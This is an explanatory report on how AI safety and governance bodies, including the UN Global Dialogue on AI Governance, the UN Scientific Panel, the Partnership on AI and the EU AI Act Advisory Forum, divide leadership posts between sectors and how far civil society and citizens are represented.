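# How AI safety bodies divide leadership between sectors, and how citizens are represented in them

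## What these bodies are and why they share leadership between sectors

A multi-stakeholder body is a standing group or formal process in which organisations from at least two sectors take part in the same deliberation or decision. An annual UN conference where ministers, company executives and campaigners discuss AI policy counts as one, but a treaty conference where only governments speak does not, nor does a company's own safety committee. Many of the bodies that advise on AI safety or write rules for AI are multi-stakeholder bodies, and many of these divide their leading posts between sectors as well as their ordinary seats.

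The sectors are industry, academia, government and civil society. Industry means the companies that build, sell or use AI, and the associations that lobby for them. Academia means universities and research institutes, and government means ministries, regulators and other public authorities. Civil society means organised non-profit groups outside government, such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer associations. It does not mean citizens at large, most of whom belong to no organisation with a place in these bodies. Some organisations can fit more than one sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is both a research institution and part of the Chinese state, and a trade association may be legally a non-profit although all its members are companies.

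### A seat, a chair and a say

A seat is a place in the body that allows its holder to attend and, usually, to speak. A chair is a person who runs the body or one of its sessions, and co-chairs and co-leads share that job. Chairs often settle the agenda, call on speakers and write up the outcome, which gives them considerable influence even without an extra vote. A say is a share in the decision itself, whether through a vote, a power to block or control of the text. A sector that has one of these does not necessarily have the others.

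The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, lets some people attend its yearly conference without a vote of their own. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) allows each delegate to bring up to two advisers for every item on the agenda. Advisers may speak only when their delegate requests it and the president of the conference agrees. An adviser may vote only if the delegate appoints them as deputy.

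A sector can also hold many of a body's seats without leading it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) presents the work of an AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The programme's two co-leads came from research institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. Its contributors came from more than forty organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Lenovo and ZTE. A smaller writing group consisted of people from Chinese research institutes and the conference itself. Companies therefore supplied many of the contributors but neither of the co-leads and nobody in the writing group, though the list of names does not show whose comments changed the text.

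Sometimes the difference between sectors' roles is a matter of wording. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the Commission's AI Office may invite developers of general-purpose models and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". On paper, this puts developers nearer to the decision, but neither role includes a vote. For the 2025 code, the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the European Commission.

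### Speaking for an organisation or for oneself

Members of the same body may also differ in whom they speak for. A representative speaks for an organisation or sector, which can instruct or replace them. A member who serves in a personal capacity does so as an individual expert and does not speak for an employer or a sector.

When delegates are meant to represent a group, other members can check whether they do. At the ILO, for example, a government must choose its employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where such organisations exist. The conference examines the delegates' credentials and can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote.

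When members serve in a personal capacity, the worry is instead that they keep their outside ties. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and appointed members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the limit on affiliations would make little sense if serving in a personal capacity ended them.

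An engineer who serves in a personal capacity can concede on the spot that outside testing should be compulsory, but this does not commit the engineer's employer. A representative moves more slowly and may be less candid, but can commit an organisation. The EU has set up one body of each kind under the AI Act. The European Commission describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which works alongside an Advisory Forum drawn from industry, academia and civil society.

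### From labour delegations to AI bodies

The ILO was founded in 1919 and remains the most formal example of shared leadership. Each member country sends four delegates to the conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. Adopting a labour convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments have half the votes and employers and workers have a quarter each, so neither governments alone nor employers and workers together can adopt a convention.

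The ILO constitution, as amended, applies the same division to the leadership. The Governing Body has 28 government members, 14 employer members and 14 worker members. It elects a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each group. Employers' and workers' delegates elect their own members, so governments do not choose who represents those groups. If a country names a worker delegate to the conference but no employer delegate, or the reverse, that delegate may sit and speak but not vote. A convention adopted by the conference binds only the countries that ratify it, but governments must put it before their national authorities within eighteen months at most.

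Internet governance produced a looser version. Engineers had negotiated the network's protocols and private bodies ran its operations, but by 2003 governments disagreed about whether existing institutions were adequate. At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva that December, they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group to prepare for negotiations. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, the private sector and civil society, who took part as equals and in their personal capacity. They defined internet governance as something the three sectors do together, "in their respective roles".

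Governments soon spelled out what those last words left open. At the second phase of WSIS, in Tunis in November 2005, they adopted the definition and declared that policy authority over the internet is the sovereign right of states. They asked for a new Internet Governance Forum, open to all stakeholders but with no oversight function and no binding powers. In December 2025, member states reaffirmed the 2005 definition and made the forum permanent in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*.

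Academia's standing has changed slightly since Tunis, where governments treated academic and technical communities as members of the other groups. By 2025 they listed those communities alongside governments, companies and civil society, which is closer to the four-way division common in AI.

The first of the AI bodies was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016 and that also has academic and civil society members. Governments and international organisations later set up their own. The UN Secretary-General formed an advisory body of 39 experts in 2023, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created both the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The EU's Advisory Forum followed in June 2026. On the whole, these bodies resemble the internet forum more than the ILO. They have many seats, but few of the bodies give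 each sector a fixed share of votes on a binding text.

### The case for sharing, and the objection to it

People who defend shared leadership usually argue that regulators cannot write sound rules for systems they do not understand, and that no sector understands AI well enough alone. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, point out that up to the end of 2024 only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most capable models, so anyone who wants to assess those models needs the companies' cooperation. They add that even the developers did not foresee how well large language models would write code. This is a reason to involve outside researchers as well as the companies.

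However, this argument mainly supports giving companies seats, rather than leadership roles. A company can share test results and explain how a system works without chairing the meeting or voting on the outcome.

Another argument for sharing leadership is that it helps win the consent of those who must carry out the body's decisions, who in AI are often companies. The reasoning is that people who have helped to shape a rule are more likely to apply it, while people shut out of the decision have little reason to compromise. *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, a retrospective volume on the 2005 group, makes a similar observation about the big UN summits, where governments kept control and the other participants remained "vocal, and sometimes strident, advocates rather than becoming consensus seekers".

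Companies' consent matters less when the state could compel the same conduct anyway. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer signs it through someone senior enough to bind the company, and may opt out of whole chapters but loses the benefits attached to them. If every developer found the code intolerable, none would sign. But the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign, so a refusal does not leave the public without a rule. Where no such law backs a code, a company that threatens to walk out has much more bargaining power.

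Legitimacy is the broadest reason for sharing leadership. People affected by a decision have a claim to be heard in it, and a rule made without them may lack authority even if it is good. At Tunis, governments based the legitimacy of internet governance on "the full participation of all stakeholders", from both developing and developed countries. Kerry and colleagues similarly argue that technical standards for AI would be more legitimate if governments, firms and civil society in poorer countries had better access to the committees that write them.

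A body can be formally open and still be hard to take part in. The Working Group on Internet Governance found in 2005 that taking part in international organisations was often expensive, particularly for developing countries, indigenous peoples, civil society groups and small firms. Some organisations restricted their documents to members or charged prohibitive prices for them, and the frequency and location of meetings kept people from remote areas away. Representation is a separate problem from access, because a rights group that has a seat may not speak for the people it says it represents.

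The usual objection to shared leadership is that it lets companies help make the rules that regulate them. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a moral hazard when private firms take a leading part in governing "the very technologies they create and sell". A firm profits from a lax rule while other people bear much of the harm. The collection of essays, from the London think tank Chatham House, still favours multi-stakeholder governance. Two of its contributors, Mira Lane and Stacey King, reject leaving critical decisions solely to developers, but they want to involve more groups while keeping industry included.

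Civil society groups have raised this objection against particular bodies. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), an explainer from a European non-profit that works on civic freedoms, asks whether the forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". One complainant told the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions, that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The complainant wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft standards and to make consultants disclose their clients. This is one party's accusation, not a finding by the Ombudsman, but the proposed remedy assumes that some of the people drafting standards speak for companies the public cannot identify.

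The objection and the argument from knowledge both rest on the fact that few companies understand the leading models. The fewer there are, the more a regulator needs them and the more easily they can steer it. Changing who holds which seats does not remove that dependence. Krasodomski and colleagues suggest reducing it directly with an international research facility, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would give public bodies their own expertise. Without such a facility, a body can give companies seats but not the chair, limit their share of the seats, or keep its output advisory.

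### What the main cases produce

The objection matters more the closer a body's output comes to law. Output is advisory when its recipients are free to ignore it. For example, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue write a summary that nobody negotiates. *UN AI Governance*, by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, argues that this lowers the summary's political weight. Output is guidance when it describes good conduct and companies choose whether to follow it. It has legal effect when following it changes a company's position in law.

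Technical standards can have legal effect without being laws. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the system meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers. The committee that drafts such standards for AI is JTC 21, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The Code of Practice falls between guidance and legal effect, since it is optional but helps signatories show compliance.

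| Case | What it does | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and other stakeholders together each year for up to two days of discussion | Advises, through a co-chairs' summary |
| Partnership on AI | Develops recommended practices for AI with members from several sectors | Guides; companies choose whether to follow |
| EU Advisory Forum | Gives the European Commission and the AI Board technical expertise and opinions on the AI Act | Advises |
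| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Sets out measures by which developers can meet their duties under the AI Act | Guides, with some legal effect: signatories may rely on it to show compliance once the AI Office and the AI Board judge it adequate |
| JTC 21 | Drafts European technical standards for AI | Legal effect: a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes the reference to a harmonised standard |

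## How the UN pairs a minister with a leader from outside government

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two ambassadors chaired the event and controlled its topics and final summary. Under them, four pairs of co-leads ran discussions on separate themes. Each pair consisted of a government minister and someone from outside government, so companies and non-profits shared the lead in these discussions but had no part in chairing the event.

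### Two ambassadors at the top

The UN General Assembly created the upper layer of leadership in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which leaves the choice of two co-chairs for each Dialogue to the Assembly's president. Developed and developing countries must supply one co-chair each. The co-chairs identify the main topics and draft a summary afterwards. The resolution doesn't require a balance between sectors or restrict the posts to diplomats, but the president chose two permanent representatives (ambassadors to the UN), Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

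Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the choice of two small states as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. But they object that high-level state officials still largely set the terms on which everyone else contributes. They also point to the absence of the United States, whose policies often shape the positions of smaller and allied countries.

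The General Assembly had listed seven subjects for discussion, which the co-chairs grouped into four themes after months of meetings and written submissions. The first theme covered only the social, economic and cultural implications of AI. The second combined capacity gaps with open-source software, and the third combined human rights with transparency and human oversight. The fourth combined safety with interoperability, which here means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical, so its leaders had to cover two large subjects in one three-hour session.

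During the preparations, the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* proposed that a member state and a "relevant stakeholder", meaning a participant from outside government, co-chair each thematic discussion. The resolution does not mention pairing a minister with an outsider. The pairing rests only on the organisers' decision, so the co-chairs of a later Dialogue could drop it without asking the General Assembly.

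### From 366 applications to four pairs

López and Tammsaar opened the call for co-leads on 13 May 2026. The United Nations asked states to put forward a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative, and stakeholders to put forward someone senior. It moved the deadline to 28 May. According to the letter announcing the result (United Nations, 2026), the call drew 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, which means many applicants must have applied more than once.

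The Dialogue's secretariat made a first analysis, and the two co-chairs then decided. In their letter, they listed six criteria: relevance to the theme, geographic balance, diversity of perspectives, expertise, level of representation and the multi-stakeholder character of the process. They also considered suitability, gender balance and the mix of stakeholders across the four themes. With only four outside posts to fill, criteria this broad could justify very different choices. The co-chairs did not weight the criteria or give a breakdown of the applicants by sector.

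They announced the pairs on 8 June, four weeks before the meeting.

| Theme | Minister | Leader from outside government |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon | Rashid Khan, co-founder of the company Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | Dominic Alexander Smith, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, executive director of DiploFoundation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI |
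| Human rights | Óscar López Águeda, Spain | Linda Bonyo, founder and chief executive of Lawyers Hub Africa |

Khan is the only one of the four outsiders who came straight from industry. Kurbalija heads a non-profit foundation that trains diplomats in digital policy, and Bonyo runs an African organisation that works on law and technology. Finlay is harder to classify because the Partnership on AI has both companies and civil society groups as members. Industry therefore had one of the four outside posts, or a share in two if Finlay is counted as partly from industry.

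None of the four co-chairs was listed with a university, but academics took part in other roles. For example, Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, moderated a panel in the safety session.

The countries and companies that build the most capable models were also largely missing from the eight posts. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the automatic transcript of the safety session, Bogantes Zamora said that institutions in the United States had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Neither the US nor the Chinese government led a theme. The leading developers had no co-lead either, and their closest link was the Partnership on AI, which companies founded. This protects the Dialogue from the charge that companies were writing their own rules, but it also meant that the people with the most direct knowledge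 of these models spoke only from the floor or on a panel, if they spoke at all.

Samba Diouf of Senegal replaced Smith of Trinidad and Tobago as the minister paired with Kurbalija before the meeting opened, according to the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* transcript. Spain's minister opened the human rights session but missed the closing plenary, where Bonyo reported for both of them. In half of the pairs, then, only the leader from outside government served from start to finish.

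### What the co-leads could do

The May call described the co-leads' job fairly broadly. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, a notice from a news service run by Kurbalija's foundation, reported that co-leads would support the design of the Dialogue, facilitate exchanges and help make participation balanced. The June letter limited their design role to helping finalise the session programmes, in coordination with the co-chairs and the UN system. Co-leads would also open the sessions and help record insights and possible follow-up. The co-chairs kept responsibility for choosing the topics, selecting the co-leads and drafting the summary.

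UN agencies also did some of the work. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office said at the start of the human rights session that her office and the World Bank had helped to conceive and support it (United Nations, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* transcript). Agency staff also made the introductions in the safety session, and moderators ran the panels. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay gave the opening speeches, called speakers from the floor and summed up at the end.

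An opening speech is still useful because it frames what follows. In the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications* transcript, Khan came "as a builder" and asked delegates for specific examples of what had worked in their countries and under what conditions. Bonyo wanted to speak for gig workers in Kenya who are managed by algorithms, and for Africans who had struggled to get visas for Geneva.

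At the closing plenary, each co-lead had two minutes to report back because, as one co-chair explained, other speakers were waiting and the co-chairs had a summary to write. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcript, Bonyo used part of her time to propose an "AI passport" that would let people travel more easily to take part in AI governance, and added that this was her personal view, not the group's. The remark suggests that she saw her role as reporting for the group, and thought she could add her own opinion if she labelled it.

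### What reached the summary

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay both set out proposals at the start of the safety session and returned to them at the end, so the session is a reasonable test of how much influence a co-lead had.

Finlay opened by proposing to strengthen the independent evidence on AI safety, get companies to disclose more and have others verify it, and measure progress against a shared baseline of good practice. Bogantes Zamora proposed what she called "minimal viable interoperability", to be in place before the 2027 Dialogue. Countries would keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible ways to report incidents. Later they could recognise one another's tests and audits. In closing, Bogantes Zamora also backed cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators from several countries jointly supervise tests of an AI application before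 its wide release. Finlay promised that the pair would include the discussion in the co-chairs' summary, along with priorities that participants had written on sticky notes.

López and Tammsaar released the summary on 8 September. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from a New York University research centre. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's central findings, which are four "areas of emerging convergence". The table compares them with the safety pair's main points in Geneva.

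| The safety pair's point | In the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|
| Different national approaches should work together | Yes |
| Participation should extend beyond governments | Yes |
| Human rights should underpin the rules | Yes, though this was also the subject of another theme |
| A shared minimum baseline, built from existing frameworks | In part: a call for coherence among existing initiatives, but no baseline |
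| Independent testing of AI systems | No |
| Disclosure by companies and shared incident reporting | No |
| Cross-border sandboxes | No |

The four areas include the general points but leave out most of the specific ones. They mention interoperable approaches, but not the words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" from the first half of the theme's title. They mention risk only as something to weigh against opportunity, and harm only in connection with human rights and children. Yet participants had heard stronger warnings. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, reminded the closing plenary of the UN Scientific Panel's finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

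This comparison has limits. The areas of convergence record broad agreement, so a proposal with less support could still be mentioned elsewhere in the 18 pages. A match also doesn't prove influence. Khan told the closing plenary that access alone does not create prosperity but capacity does, and the co-chairs' first area of convergence calls for building "capacity, not access alone". The two statements are similar, but other speakers in Geneva had made much the same point.

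The search for agreement among so many governments explains the missing proposals better than the weak position of outsiders does, because the sandboxes and shared incident reporting were the minister's points at least as much as Finlay's, and they dropped out too. The Center on International Cooperation says that the inclusiveness of any universal forum makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. On this evidence, the division that mattered was between the two people who wrote the summary and everyone else, including ministers.

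### What the safety pair proposed afterwards

Two weeks later, on 21 September, the pair published their own proposals in a *Fortune* magazine article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026). They argued that developers should release new AI systems only after independent tests of the systems' capabilities against agreed thresholds. They also said that developers should publish their safety protocols and that incidents should be monitored and reported after release. These proposals went further than their closing remarks in Geneva, where they had called for independent evaluation but had not made release depend on it.

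They then listed steps that the UN could take immediately. The first was a formal channel from the Scientific Panel into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027, because the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who discuss them work separately. The second was a common reference baseline for safety, grounded in human rights law. The pair would assemble it from existing texts, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. A country could then see what minimum already exists and decide what to add.

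They also proposed a trust fund, like the one for the UN's climate science panel, to cover the costs of governments, researchers and civil society groups that cannot afford to attend. A small group of countries would pilot a few cross-border sandboxes and share the results, much as financial regulators already test new products together through the Global Financial Innovation Network.

None of this has formal standing at the UN, and the two former co-leads had to make their case in a magazine. Their former role gave people a reason to listen. Their agreement is also of some interest in itself, because a minister and the head of a body whose founders include large AI companies both endorsed compulsory testing before release.

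### Experts who elect their own chairs

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also mixes people from different sectors, but its members serve in a personal capacity. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that the Dialogue did not admit people who acted solely in a personal capacity. Khan, Kurbalija, Finlay and Bonyo all came as heads or founders of organisations, although the two ambassadors, rather than other companies or non-profits, chose them.

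After an open call, the UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people for the panel, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly asked for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and balance by geography and gender, and it barred employees of the UN system. It reserved no seats for any sector, but eTrade for all describes the members as experts from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community.

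The panel then elects two co-chairs from its members, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The Dialogue has the same North–South rule, but the panel's members choose their co-chairs themselves instead of having a diplomat appoint them. The co-chairs take questions from the General Assembly about the panel's work up to twice a year. Governments do not vote on the panel's annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

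Before the General Assembly settled on this design, a group linked to Oxford University suggested keeping the sectors apart. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the main report. The committee would exclude anyone whom a company or government currently employed, or paid significant sums as a consultant, but former employees could join. Industry and civil society would each have a separate advisory council, which would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts.

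The reasoning is that people in industry know the most about what AI systems can do, and may share more of what they know if meetings are regular, while civil society groups can report how the technology affects marginalised people. Separate councils let the experts hear from both without letting either help write the report. The proposal made a partial exception for industry by allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each of the working groups that would supply material for the report.

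Each council could add a footnote to the finished report only if its members were unanimous, so any single member could block one. An industry council would include large developers, small firms and companies that only use AI, so a footnote they all agreed on would carry weight. The plan gave governments more power. A council of 40 member states would approve the report, any one of them could attach a dissenting footnote, and two-thirds could change the wording.

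Separating companies from rights groups has a drawback that Morse and colleagues do not dwell on. If the two advise separately, neither hears the other's claims or can correct them on the spot. The experts, who have the least inside knowledge of the companies, have to do all the cross-checking.

The General Assembly did not adopt the councils or the ban on industry ties. Instead, it required disclosure of interests and allowed informal consultation with outside experts. The actual panel is therefore more independent of governments than the one in the Oxford plan, but less strictly independent of companies.

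### The 2027 Dialogue

Two ambassadors will again lead the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The page lists no thematic co-leads, but they may still be appointed, since the 2026 call for them went out less than eight weeks before the meeting.

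The new co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had. Besides organising the event and writing a summary, they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel. The co-chairs must consider earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, but only governments will agree on the common understandings.

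This affects the two members of each 2026 pair differently. Costa Rica can bring the idea of a safety baseline into those consultations, while the Partnership on AI can only submit it and hope that a government takes it up. The scientists may get a better hearing. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation in New York, urges Williams and Cha to use the panel's work to guide both the consultations and the structure of the meeting. This is close to the first request that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay made in September.

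## Boards with equal seats and forums with a duty of balance

The organisers of the UN Dialogue had eight thematic posts, so they could pair each minister with an outsider. A standing body has more seats to divide and must maintain the division as members leave. Some bodies use parity, which gives two or more sectors the same number of seats, as on the Partnership on AI's board. Others use a balance rule, which requires a fair mix of sectors without fixing equal numbers. The EU AI Act sets such a rule for the Advisory Forum.

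Anyone can check parity by counting seats, but a balance rule requires someone to judge whether the mix is fair. For the Forum, the European Commission makes that judgement about members it chose itself. Both rules depend on how organisations are first assigned to sectors, which can affect the result more than the rule itself.

### Six companies and six non-profits

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. At the start, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind shared the sixth company seat, which alternates between them each year, so one corporate group did not get two directors. The Partnership also recruited six non-profit directors, including people from civil society, universities and philanthropy.

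Under this rule, companies have half the board and several other kinds of organisation share the rest. Industry is the only one of the four sectors with a guaranteed number of seats. Civil society has no such guarantee, because a non-profit half made up entirely of university professors would satisfy the rule. The rule also protects companies as much as it restrains them, because non-profits cannot take more than half the board, however many join the Partnership.

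The Partnership on AI later changed its bylaws and planned to grow its board to 18 directors over three years (*Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*), which means nine from each side under strict parity. The new bylaws also opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. This could change the board's discussions even though companies keep the same share of seats, because the founding companies all developed AI themselves, whereas a bank or a retailer mostly buys it and may want the developers to disclose more.

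The same announcement also describes the rule as a "multistakeholder balance" between for-profit entities and "public benefit entities", which include non-profit, public and academic organisations. A balance is a weaker promise than equal numbers, and public benefit entities are a wider group than non-profits. A state-owned broadcaster or a government research agency would count as a public benefit entity but perhaps not as a non-profit.

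Equal seats matter only for the decisions that the board takes. The Partnership on AI's directors oversee the organisation, approve its overall research and strategy, and vote on every application to join, but they do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership says this prevents directors from dictating its recommendations, even when these go against the founding companies' profit interests. The restriction also applies to the non-profit directors, who cannot use their half of the board to strengthen a recommendation they find weak.

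Equal representation on the board therefore applies to decisions about what the Partnership works on and whom it admits, but not to the wording of its guidance. Keeping the board out of the wording is a reasonable protection against a company that wants to edit an awkward report, but it is less useful against a board that prefers not to commission the report, since approving the strategy includes choosing the subjects.

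### Who pays, and who took the chair

In its review of 2025, the Partnership on AI reported that companies provided 53% of its revenue and philanthropic organisations 47%. The Partnership began with multi-year grants from the companies that held the six original company seats. Today every company that joins makes an annual contribution.

The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as charitable gifts towards general running costs, which donors cannot reserve for a particular project. A company therefore cannot pay for a study and expect a convenient result. It can still give less the following year if it dislikes what the Partnership publishes, and general funding is hard to replace because it pays for salaries and rent. Foundations, which provide 47% of the revenue, can do the same and matter nearly as much. The non-profit members have less bargaining power. When one leaves, as the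 digital rights group Access Now did in 2020, the Partnership loses credibility and expertise, but probably little money.

The Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, the British public broadcaster, became chair of its board in 2026, the Partnership's tenth year. He succeeded Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research. The two vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at the American bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, whom the Partnership describes as coming from the non-profit sector. An earlier chair, Eric Horvitz, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

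The chair has thus passed from a founding company to an organisation that is not a company in the usual sense. Companies hold one of the three posts if one counts the BBC as a public benefit entity, and two if one counts it as a company. The Partnership's headline mentioned "BBC R&D, Capital One, and the Nonprofit Sector", which doesn't place the BBC in either group.

### A forum of 174 appointed members

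EU law requires the Advisory Forum to have "a balanced selection of stakeholders, including industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society and academia", according to the European Commission's *Article 67* page (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). The membership must also balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Within the commercial group, it must balance SMEs and other companies, which stops a handful of very large firms from taking all the business seats.

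Article 67 gives no numbers for any of this. The Commission appoints the members, who must have recognised expertise in AI, and it also considered gender, geography and knowledge of particular industries. Each criterion is sensible, but it gives the Commission another reason for choosing one applicant over another and makes it harder for a rejected group to show that the selection was unfair. The expertise requirement also favours organisations that already work on AI. A tenants' union may know a great deal about how automated screening affects people looking for a home but employ nobody who would count as an AI expert.

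The call for applications to the AI Act Advisory Forum opened on 17 July 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to CADE's *European Commission ppens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). The Commission received more than 700 applications and announced 174 members on 1 June 2026, so fewer than one in four applications succeeded.

Five permanent members sit alongside them, bringing the total to 179. Two are EU agencies, the Fundamental Rights Agency and the cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the other three are the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a request for new standards and when it drafts common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission writes itself. CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the AI standards,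 therefore help to advise on the requests they will later receive. They know better than most members what a standards committee can deliver, but they also have an interest in how the Commission words the request.

The appointed members come from industry, academia and civil society. Brejlová's Czech news report, *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, manufacturers such as Bosch and Philips, and the trade associations DigitalEurope, BDI and ACEA. Nicola Gatti, a professor at the Politecnico di Milano, is also a member, according to the university's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). Zuzanna Warso represents the non-profit Open Future (2026), and the civic freedoms group ECNL has a seat.

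Unlike the Partnership's directors, the Forum's members do not set their body's programme. Article 67 provides for the Forum to give opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and does not mention opinions on the Forum's own initiative. Even a well-balanced Forum could therefore have no say on questions it is not asked.

### Fourteen months from applications to co-chairs

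The Commission announced the members eight and a half months after the deadline. On 29 April 2026, before the announcement, 30 organisations and five individuals sent an open letter to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, which ECNL (2026) published. They wrote that they had asked several times for a timetable and had not received enough information.

The signatories' main complaint was that, in the meantime, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents national governments, were discussing prohibited uses, high-risk systems and fundamental rights mostly between themselves. An outside group could contribute only if it had contacts in Brussels and knew whom to approach. Many groups that work with the people most affected by AI have neither, and uncertain funding makes it hard for them to keep staff available for a body that might start at any time. The signatories accepted that the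 AI Office had held some separate consultations with public interest groups, but they wanted regular consultation.

They also saw a benefit in having companies and rights groups meet together, because each would learn what the others were telling the Commission. The Oxford plan for the UN's scientific panel would have kept them apart.

According to ECNL, the Forum was set up too late to advise on the guidelines on prohibited uses and high-risk systems, or on the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. No one can know whether its advice would have changed any of them, since the Commission could have ignored it and the members might not have agreed. But the delay did not affect everyone equally, because a large company with an office in Brussels could put its case to the Commission without the Forum, while a small non-profit may have had no other regular way to do so.

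The Forum had no co-chairs or rules of procedure when it first met on 19 June. It settled both at its second meeting on 16 November, fourteen months after applications closed and more than three months after enforcement of the Act was due to begin. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera and Catarina Santos Nunes as co-chairs for two years. Lázaro Cabrera is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, a digital rights non-profit that had signed the April letter. Santos Nunes is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells software for predicting business trends.

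The Commission describes one co-chair as representing the Forum's non-commercial views and the other its commercial views. Article 67 requires the members to elect their co-chairs by the same criteria of balance that apply to the membership. With only two posts, the obvious way to meet that requirement is to take one from each side, so the two sides are equally represented among the co-chairs even though the rule sets no numbers for the seats. Neither co-chair comes from a university or from a company known for building the largest models.

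The members also adopted the rules of procedure, which the Commission says give the Forum a clear framework for making decisions. The Commission did not explain in its announcement how the Forum will settle disagreements. ECNL had sent the Commission recommendations on behalf of rights groups and researchers, and had identified voting and the composition of working groups as among the things that would decide whether the Forum was fair.

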